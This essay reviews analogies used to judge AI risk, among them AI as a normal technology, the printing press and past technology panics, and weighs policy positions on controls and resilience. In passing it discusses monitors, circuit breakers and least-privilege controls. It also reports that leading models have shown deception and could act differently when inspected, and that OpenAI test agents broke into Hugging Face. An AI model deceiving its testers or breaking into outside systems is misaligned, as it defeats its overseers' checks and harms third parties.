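Narayanan and Kapoor draw on David's history in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal technology" to describe AI now, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. They oppose the view that AI is something like a separate species, which may soon become a superintelligence and escape human control.

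Their first step is to separate stages that people tend to run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion then has an early part, in which individuals try the products, and a later one, in which organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk of the same name for the World Bank, gave each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

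| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether it helps people at work | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

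A large advance at the first stage doesn't by itself advance the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks mostly measure the parts of a job that are easy to mark, and that the parts whose automation would change a profession are the hardest to test.

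"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because no company could safely put many more cars on the road after each small improvement. Medicine and economic policy have the same problem, since some of the knowledge comes only from trials on people, which societies limit for good reason. Much of what an organisation knows also isn't written down, so an AI system can't simply read it.

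This argument is strong for cars and hospitals but much weaker for work that a computer can simulate or check by itself, as AlphaZero shows. It also depends on somebody having the power and the wish to slow things down. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes tasks, and they called the rate of adoption key to watch. They and their critics interpret the current figures very differently.

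### Control without drastic measures

Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but Narayanan and Kapoor also need to argue that the response will work. They begin by separating capability from power. *AGI is not a milestone*, another essay of theirs from 2025, defines capability as being able to solve specified tasks correctly and power as being able to change one's surroundings. A model's power depends on what people connect it to, while its capabilities are the same wherever it runs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely and want to limit power.

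Narayanan and Kapoor reject both of the obvious ways to keep AI under human control. Having a person approve every decision would remove most of the benefit of automation, and the person would end up approving decisions without checking them. Relying on alignment leaves safety to the model itself. Most of the methods they recommend come from older kinds of engineering. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can watch for unusual behaviour while it runs, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. The rule of "least privilege" gives each program access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

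"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will mostly want controls on AI, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Of the four self-driving companies it compares as an example, Waymo was the most careful and did best. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. Where the market gives companies too little incentive, the paper calls for regulation, as happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking.

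Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. If a car crashes, people can usually tell who made it, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Nobody can easily trace a teenager's depression or a country's bad politics to a recommendation algorithm, so neither customers nor regulators have put much pressure on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large exception for an argument about catastrophe.

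Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend, the most speculative of the major risks. They argue that a system that took orders too literally, such as a robot that robbed a shop to get paperclips quickly, would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. But a system could behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. Their reassurance therefore depends on detection methods that are still unproven. The history of electricity offers no precedent for this problem, because motors do not behave differently when they are inspected.

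Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face. One could answer that a test with a route to the outside world is already a kind of deployment, and that this one lacked least privilege. That is fair, but it means that controls have to start inside the laboratory, where slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives no protection.

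### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor have opposed the comparison with nuclear weapons for years, for reasons that depend on how it is used. For accidents, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build bombs but did not race in the same way to build power stations, because the damage from a carelessly run station would fall mainly on the country that ran it. In many countries, public anger then held the industry back. They expect accidents with AI to work similarly, which would give governments little reason to compete by lowering their standards. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the damage would fall mainly on the country responsible. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and harm from a program that can act over the internet is even less likely to stay in one country.

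*AGI is not a milestone* argues that people will disagree about whether a company has built artificial general intelligence, and that its economic effects will have to wait for products, training and new laws. By contrast, an explosion could settle whether the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. This difference is a good reason not to plan around a single date for AGI. It is less reassuring about safety, since a dangerous capability that nobody can clearly observe is harder to regulate than a bomb test.

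A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan's third reason, given in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rival states can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands while some companies sell access to strong models and others release theirs for anyone to download.

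### Resilience in place of restricted access

Their main policy advice is therefore that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep working. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, to argue that the better defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether a salesman or a thief will send it, and a model strict enough to stop the thief would be useless to the salesman. Spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff who know what to look for are better defences. For biological weapons, the paper proposes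 that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restrictions create new dangers. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same models and share their flaws. Computer worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, because most computers ran Microsoft Windows. And a government that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one.

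Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into groups. Most should help whatever AI turns out to be, including better early warning, whistleblower protection, accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. One group, which promotes open models and stronger competition, would help if AI is a normal technology, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these policies, and want governments to be ready to change course. Somebody who thinks uncontrollable AI is fairly likely would have good reason to reject this group of policies, because a model can't be recalled once people everywhere have copies.

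In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought the risks of AI "abnormal". They point out that a criminal or a terrorist doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator before using AI to do harm. Slow adoption, like that of electricity in factories, therefore doesn't protect against misuse. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

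They turn to the history of computer security for that. Automatic tools that find flaws in software have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them well, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The American government also once treated encryption software as something close to a weapon, restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the two men also recall that 15-year-olds could for a time knock major shopping sites offline, and they say earlier government action might have spared people some of the harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

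They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, requiring a licence for every new model would be severe. Voluntary testing before release is mild, and they think it could give defenders useful time.

The hardest problem for resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves, is that it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and small utilities to improve their defences. They describe the American record on this as underwhelming. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much easier. If governments are as slow as Kapoor and Narayanan say, a few months of restricted access could be more valuable than they allow, because the defences they prefer won't be ready in time.

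### What "normal" means

Many readers took the title to mean that AI was nothing special. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and chatbots had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and by feeding some users' delusions. They said that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

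Interest in the normal-technology view rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it made no sense to adopt their view for that reason, since they had predicted slow effects even if the models kept improving quickly. By the same reasoning, refuting them would take evidence that organisations were changing as fast as the models, not just an impressive new model.

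The guide separates the economic argument from the safety argument and says that a reader can consistently accept either without the other. People who cite electricity as a reason not to worry about AI therefore need more than the history of the dynamo, which supports only the economic argument. The safety argument rests on engineering controls, business incentives and the balance between attack and defence, and it would need the same support even if factories had electrified in a year.

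Recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, could undermine both halves of the argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space because they thought better technical design could not remove obstacles in the outside world. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

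### The restatement of November 2026

By late 2026 they were giving that possibility much more attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. The paper charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives take only the first seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The paper puts some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, because those critics also think that everything depends on how fast the models improve. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI are in the opposite corner. The new group wants to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

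Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are an obstacle, but ask whether simulations or regulatory reform could make them faster without making them less safe. The owner of a steam-powered factory faced a similar choice when he had to decide whether to accept its shafts as they were or redesign them.

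Kapoor and colleagues keep much of the 2025 position. They still call AI a general-purpose technology and expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They still regard alignment as only one defence among many and resilience as the neglected one. But the emphasis has changed. In the four theses that open the announcement, they write of "advanced AI" and a "turbulent period", and they don't repeat the earlier estimate of decades. They are also more critical of resistance to change, such as opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and say that existing institutions need serious reform as well as protection.

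The clearest change is that self-improvement has gone from a side issue to the first item on the research agenda. *AGI is not a milestone* had already called for early warning systems, so this isn't a complete reversal. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where a computer or an expert can easily check the answer. They think it lags far behind on open-ended work, and that most tests of self-improvement measure the wrong kind of work. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers rejected. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

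## The printing press as a promise and as a warning

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to argue that people will have time to adapt to AI. People who compare AI to the printing press usually mean a larger and less predictable change. After Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, cheap books helped bring about the Reformation, modern science and mass literacy, but also contributed to religious wars and witch trials. Optimists about AI mostly acknowledge the violence and say the press was worth it, while others take the two centuries after Gutenberg as a warning.

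### "Take the plunge"

The economist Tyler Cowen made a bold version of the optimistic argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He wrote that most living Americans had never experienced radical technological change, and that AI was about to change that. He compared AI to the printing press, which enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have helped bring on Europe's religious wars. He thought anyone replaying history would still "take the printing press in a heartbeat."

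Cowen's main premise was that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of what it would change, and he thought the same of fossil fuels and fire. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific forecast is unlikely, including extinction. He also suspected that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future.

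Cowen then denied that waiting was a safe choice. He argued that the quiet period was ending anyway, saw no prospect of international cooperation, and preferred American leadership in AI to Chinese leadership. He concluded, "So we should take the plunge." He still supported alignment research and had funded some of it.

James Dewar's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), written for the research organisation RAND, had made a similar argument about the internet. Dewar pointed out that nobody intended the press to cause the Reformation, and that the press's important effects took more than a century to become clear. He expected unintended consequences to dominate the internet's future too, and advised governments to leave it unregulated and to experiment with policy. His forecast has held up well, but his advice is more doubtful, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of social media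 suggests.

The media theorist Jeff Jarvis is less certain about where AI is going but also sceptical of controls. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he says that people at first distrusted print because anybody could publish a pamphlet and readers couldn't tell where it came from. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived only around 1600. Asked about controlling AI, Jarvis replied, "Well, why do you want to? To what end?" He wants historians, anthropologists and other humanists in the discussion because he thinks the danger lies in what people do with the technology.

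Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has compared AI to the printing press most persistently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he says that the press made everybody smarter and that the Enlightenment would not have happened without it. He adds that it also caused 200 years of religious conflict, but that hardly anyone would now call its overall effect negative.

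By 2026 LeCun was using the printing press comparison to argue against specific restrictions. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) reprints a speech at the United Nations in which LeCun likened limits on access to AI for security reasons to limits on printing in the 15th century, and called them "medieval obscurantism." In June he applied the comparison to an American decision to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

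LeCun wants governments to support open models that anyone can adapt. He expects people to get most of their information from AI assistants, and thinks letting a few companies control all of them would be as dangerous as letting a few owners control every newspaper. His new company, AMI Labs, follows the open-source model, so he has a stake in this, but his worry about concentrated power is still reasonable.

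LeCun's comparison with printing depends on his view, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that large language models spread knowledge rather than generate it. This is a fair description of a chatbot that explains a textbook. It doesn't describe the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they carried out an attack, and a press can only print instructions for one. In his UN speech, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models can invent new things "a little bit." Coding is also the skill an AI system needs to attack other computers or help build its successor.

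### The Ottoman ban

Optimists often cite the Ottoman Empire to show what happens to a society that resists a new technology. Hetzner (2023), in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, reports a speech in which Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, said of the press, "The Middle East banned it for 200 years." In his telling, calligraphers begged the sultan to protect their jobs, religious scholars warned of fake Qurans, and advisers proposed to ban printing and see what happened to other societies. Their concerns match current worries about AI: unemployment, misinformation and the unknown. LeCun told a similar story on Fridman's podcast, but said the ban covered only Arabic, and credited Al Olama with the part about the calligraphers.

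Historians have found no decree by an Ottoman sultan banning print. Kathryn Schwartz investigated the supposed ban in a 2017 article, "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?", which her former teacher Ann Blair explains in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). Schwartz found evidence of two sultans' decrees about printing, and both helped it. In 1588 Murad III protected two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

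Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French priest and travel writer. In 1584 Thevet wrote that Bayezid II had forbidden printed books on pain of death in 1483, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Blair explains that the story survived because Europeans could cite it as proof of Eastern inferiority, and 19th-century Ottoman writers could cite it to argue for limiting the influence of religion. Cowen's own blog, Marginal Revolution, published Schwartz's summary of her findings as *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), seven months before Al Olama's speech.

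Something did keep Ottoman Muslims from printing for a long time. The blogger Roger Pearse (2009) collects the decrees and travellers' reports in *Printing banned by Islam?* and concludes that there was a ban "in practical effect," whether or not a sultan ever signed one. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay wrote in the 16th century that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal printed in several languages in Turkey but were not allowed to print Turkish or Arabic. Nicolay's account is close to LeCun's version, though the rule may have applied only to non-Muslims.

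Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had been an Ottoman prisoner of war and spoke Turkish, denied that the law forbade printing. He said the Turks did not want to deprive Constantinople's copyists, who he said numbered 90,000, of their living. His account is some evidence that concern for scribes held printing back. But he knew the empire more than 150 years after Selim's supposed order and described only a general reluctance, so his account does not support the story that calligraphers persuaded the sultan to ban printing.

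The years after 1727 are also hard to explain by a ban. Ahmed's decree praised printing at length and excluded only religious subjects, yet Müteferrika printed only about 16 works before he died in 1746, according to a Victorian magazine that Pearse quotes. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing to the nineteenth century. Religious books may have been much of the market, so the exclusion could explain part of the delay. But the Ottoman case is poor evidence that regulation makes a country fall behind, because printing grew little even after the decree allowed it.

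Europe had opponents of printing too. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* describes a critic who called the press a "whore" and printers "asses," and who asked the Doge of Venice in 1473 or 1474 to ban printing. Venice instead became one of the great printing cities of Europe. Because he failed, his case can't show what Venice would have lost under a ban, even though he looks foolish now.

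### What else printing needed

The optimists also credit the press with much that it could not have done alone. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Sonja Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, attacks the title phrase as a slogan that Sam Altman and other AI promoters repeat. She points out that people had been printing in some form since the cylinder seals of ancient Mesopotamia. Gutenberg's trade also depended on paper, roads and rivers to carry the books, and customers who could already read. She adds that the press made a product cheaper, which is different from giving people political power, and that much of what it printed was rubbish.

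Drimmer overstates her case when she calls the slogan a lie, because scale mattered. By the estimate Dewar cites, European presses produced as many copies in their first 50 years as scribes had in the previous thousand. Drimmer's better point is that a machine's benefits depend on what surrounds it, as factory owners found with electric motors. Anyone who uses the press to predict what AI will do for knowledge should name AI's equivalents of the paper, the roads and the readers. Readers who can tell good output from bad may be the hardest to supply.

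Ada Palmer, a historian and novelist, doubts that AI is a new printing press. Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change* quotes her interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. In it, she recalls people in Silicon Valley asking whether they have had six Gutenberg revolutions in a row. "And I say no, we're having one Gutenberg revolution: the computer," she says. Palmer counts the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as stages of that revolution, much as pamphlets and newspapers were later stages of printing.

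If Palmer is right, people looking for a precedent should spend less time on 1450 and more on the past few decades of computing, where cases such as social media and computer security have records, courts and statistics to learn from. But her grouping is weaker if one stage differs greatly from the last. People wrote newspapers just as they had written pamphlets, while an AI agent that pursues a task for hours without supervision is a larger change from earlier software.

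### Printed manuals for witch-hunters

The historian Yuval Noah Harari treats the printing press as a warning in his 2024 book *Nexus*. He argues against the belief that more information leads to more truth, and his main example from the age of print is the witch hunt, which he calls "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information" (quoted in *AI futures*, 2026). According to Wink's *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), Harari notes that Copernicus's 1543 book sold far fewer copies than *The Hammer of Witches*, a handbook for finding and convicting witches. The comparison is a little unfair to readers of the time, since Copernicus wrote a technical book for astronomers.

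Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Belief in witches was much older, so historians have long wondered why the large hunts began when they did. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether printing helped cause them. The *Hammer of Witches*, which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487, taught that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy, a theory previously held mostly by theologians and inquisitors. It urged ordinary judges to try witches, using torture and hearsay that courts normally did not allow.

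The study follows 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. For each city and year from 1400 to 1650, a statistical model estimates the odds of a first trial. The main factor is the number of editions of the *Hammer* printed in the previous ten years. The model also accounts for nearby trials, trade links, religious battles, weather and the form of city government.

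When the number of recent editions rose from the average of about 1.1 to about 2.8, the odds of a first trial rose by 29.7 percent. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3 to 73 percent, and first trials were rare in any given year. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest. Nearby trials mattered much more. A comparable rise in the number of people recently tried close to a city more than tripled its odds of a first trial.

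The study can't show whether the book caused the trials. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that rose and fell with the printing could produce the same pattern. More trials near the cities where the book was printed would be stronger evidence, but the researchers looked for this and did not find it. They argue that this is because books travel. Printers may also have responded to an existing appetite for persecution, though only five of the nine cities that printed the *Hammer* held trials.

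Court history adds some support. Nuremberg's city council consulted the *Hammer* as early as 1489, and authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s. Overall, print probably helped the persecution spread but probably wasn't its main cause. Harari goes further when he calls the persecution a "catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information".

The *Hammer* also made up less than half a percent of the titles published in any city that printed it. Someone judging the press by its typical titles would have missed it, just as a safety test that samples a model's typical answers can miss a rare harmful use.

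### Scott Alexander's reply to Cowen

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accuses Cowen in the post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* of reasoning that because nobody can predict anything about AI, "it'll be fine." Alexander gives the counterexample of astronomers seeing an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe just because they couldn't predict what would happen.

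Alexander then tries to repair the argument. Cowen may mean that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't either. But one could equally say that more intelligent species of early humans kept replacing less intelligent ones, which suggests the opposite, and Alexander thinks Cowen gave no argument for choosing one reference class over the other. Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated risk of a danger by thinking up more alternatives. Alexander also rejects the rule that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it, which he says doctors applied to the new coronavirus when they had no evidence that it spread between people. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33 percent.

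Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but wrong that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 percent. That rule has the same fault he finds in counting outcomes, because the answer changes with how one divides up the possibilities. Cowen, for his part, isn't consistently agnostic. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is also a forecast about a radical technology.

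*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more practical objection. Engineers can often tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect society in a century. Some warnings about AI are similar, since predicting that a system will deceive its testers is more like predicting a meltdown than predicting that the printing press would contribute to the Reformation.

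Alexander says little about Cowen's claim that standing still isn't an option, which could be true even if AI is dangerous. Cowen does not seem to have answered Alexander directly. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes a later interview in which Cowen said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world."

### Policy for a technology with large gains and decades of violence

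Cowen and LeCun are probably right that the press did more good than harm. But governments could allow the press and still limit its harms. A city council could leave the *Hammer* on sale and still refuse to torture suspects or accept hearsay. Doten-Snitker and colleagues note that strong and secure rulers generally tried to suppress witch-hunting. Harari's remedy is similar. According to Doria's *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, he wants institutions that can detect and fix their own errors before a society's power exceeds its judgment.

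The countries that gained most from printing also regulated it. England licensed its presses for much of the 16th and 17th centuries, and Newton's *Principia* of 1687 carries a licence on its title page. Licensing also did harm, through censorship and monopoly. Ali Ekber Cinar, a legal researcher, found that people needed both money and a direct connection to printing to influence the rules. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) concludes that a broad range of people should be involved in regulating AI. This would address LeCun's fear that safety rules will entrench a few companies, without requiring governments to give up on rules.

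The history of the press therefore gives some support to letting a technology spread while strengthening the courts, schools and agencies that deal with the results. That approach depends on having time to respond and on people being in a position to prevent harm. A witch-hunting manual could lead to a death only if a reader, an accuser and a judge went along with it, and each of them could refuse, whereas an AI agent can carry out many steps without anyone's approval.

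The comparison also depends on the harm being survivable. Cowen can judge that the press was worth the religious wars because Europe recovered from them, but nobody could make that judgment after human extinction. A government could reasonably apply the comparison to chatbots that spread false rumours and still require safety tests before a company releases a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

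## AI fears as the latest technology panic

People also play down fears of AI by comparing them with earlier fears of radio, comic books and the cinema. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that could soon take control and turn people into "degenerate serfs." Kitson believes every new technology sets off such an overblown panic. Researchers have studied these panics for decades. One of the best-known recent studies concludes that governments should act sooner, although a think tank has used it to argue that people worry too much.

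### Moral panics and new media

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a book about the mods and rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside brawls got enormous press coverage. In a moral panic, people come to see a group, event or thing as a threat to their society's values. The press describes it in stereotypes, and editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it and propose remedies. The alarm eventually dies down.

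Later writers extended the idea to "media panics" and "techno-panics." *Social media and moral panics* lists some of their triggers: penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian serials), pinball machines, comic books and the violent videos that the British press called "video nasties" in the 1980s. Each time, adults worried mainly about young people.

A panic is by definition out of proportion to the threat, so calling an alarm a panic requires knowing how big the threat is. People can check this for radio in hindsight, but the two sides of the AI debate disagree about how big the threat is. Anyone who calls the alarm about AI a panic is therefore assuming the answer, unless they have separate evidence that the danger is small.

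### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, asks why panics about new technology keep coming back and why research never settles them. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

Orben's cycle of technology panics starts with what she calls panic creation. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, and children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror stories on the radio and in films, and said many of them listened much as an alcoholic drinks. Orben thinks such fears spread easily because people assume that a technology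 changes society and that society has little control over it. They then blame the technology for whatever already worries them about the young.

In the second stage, political outsourcing, politicians take up the cause and leave scientists to find the solution. A politician who attacks a new medium looks like a champion of children and avoids harder subjects such as poverty. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and Senator Estes Kefauver led a congressional investigation into them. Restrictions on comics followed, but teenage aggression continued.

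Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers begin by asking whether the whole technology harms all children. Later they distinguish between age groups and kinds of content, and ask whether children who are already troubled seek out the medium. When a new technology arrives, they return to the crude first question because they have no theory for applying results from one medium to the next. They have asked about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media in turn. One researcher complained about this repetition as early as 1951.

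In the last stage, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and the public starts worrying about something else. This matters for anyone who cites old panics as false alarms, because in Orben's account research didn't end the fear of any of these media by showing that they were safe. The fear ended because people moved on to the next one.

Orben still expects that somebody will eventually invent a truly harmful technology. She draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society depends on it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. She considers it extreme to make companies prove a product harmless before selling it. Instead she suggests "science courts," panels of experts that would recommend a policy before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results and correct the policy.

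Orben has since become more critical of technology companies. In a *Science* article summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias write that these companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation, much as oil and chemical firms did. They want governments to require less evidence of harm before testing remedies, and even less when a company obstructs independent research.

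The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, hosted Orben on its podcast. The episode, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), introduces her work with a remark about "generations of fear mongers" who blamed society's ills on everything from books to email. The remark is a fair use of her historical work, but it leaves out her advice.

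### The Tech Panic Cycle

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, applied a similar cycle to AI in May 2023. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, divide it into four phases:

1. **Trusting Beginnings.** Few people know the technology. Alarmists can't yet point to misuse, so they warn of imaginary harms.
2. **Rising Panic.** Journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat the warnings until they reach a "height of hysteria."
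3. **Deflating Fears.** The public uses the technology, likes it and stops listening.
4. **Moving On.** People laugh at the old fears, and the alarmists find a new target.

Grady and Castro illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and films. Victorian newspapers blamed novels for suicides and runaway boys. In the 1920s the press blamed jazz for murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro put generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the cycle's second phase.

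People who see AI fears as the latest technology panic expect critics to reply that this time is different. They have a good answer to one critic of the technology industry, Tristan Harris, who once said that nobody had accused the bicycle of ruining society. Newspapers had accused it of causing insanity and bodily ailments, and of deranging women.

### Thierer, Andreessen and Cato

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has written about "technopanics" since well before ChatGPT. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They object in particular to fear appeals, which try to persuade people by frightening them, and threat inflation, which makes a danger look bigger than the evidence warrants. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them sensibly. In their account, the signs of a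 technopanic include talk of godlike machines and end times, repeated references to *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls that don't mention the drawbacks. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached a much larger audience with *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He claims that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, has started a moral panic. He admits that many new technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear, but he complains that hysteria makes the serious concerns harder to deal with.

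So Andreessen needs another argument to dismiss the idea that AI could kill everyone. He calls the idea a category error because, he says, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it doesn't want anything any more than a toaster does. This argument has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The agents were not alive, and it made no difference to the company whether they "wanted" to attack it.

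The argument was still current in November 2026, when the libertarian Cato Institute published *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary by the journalist Rikki Schlott. Schlott (2026) grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but calls history "a helpful guide," and the rest of the title is that technology makes lives better, not worse. That claim is broader than the claim that fears about AI are another panic. A technology can make most lives better and still justify some of the warnings about it, as cars have done.

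### Allow first, regulate proven harms

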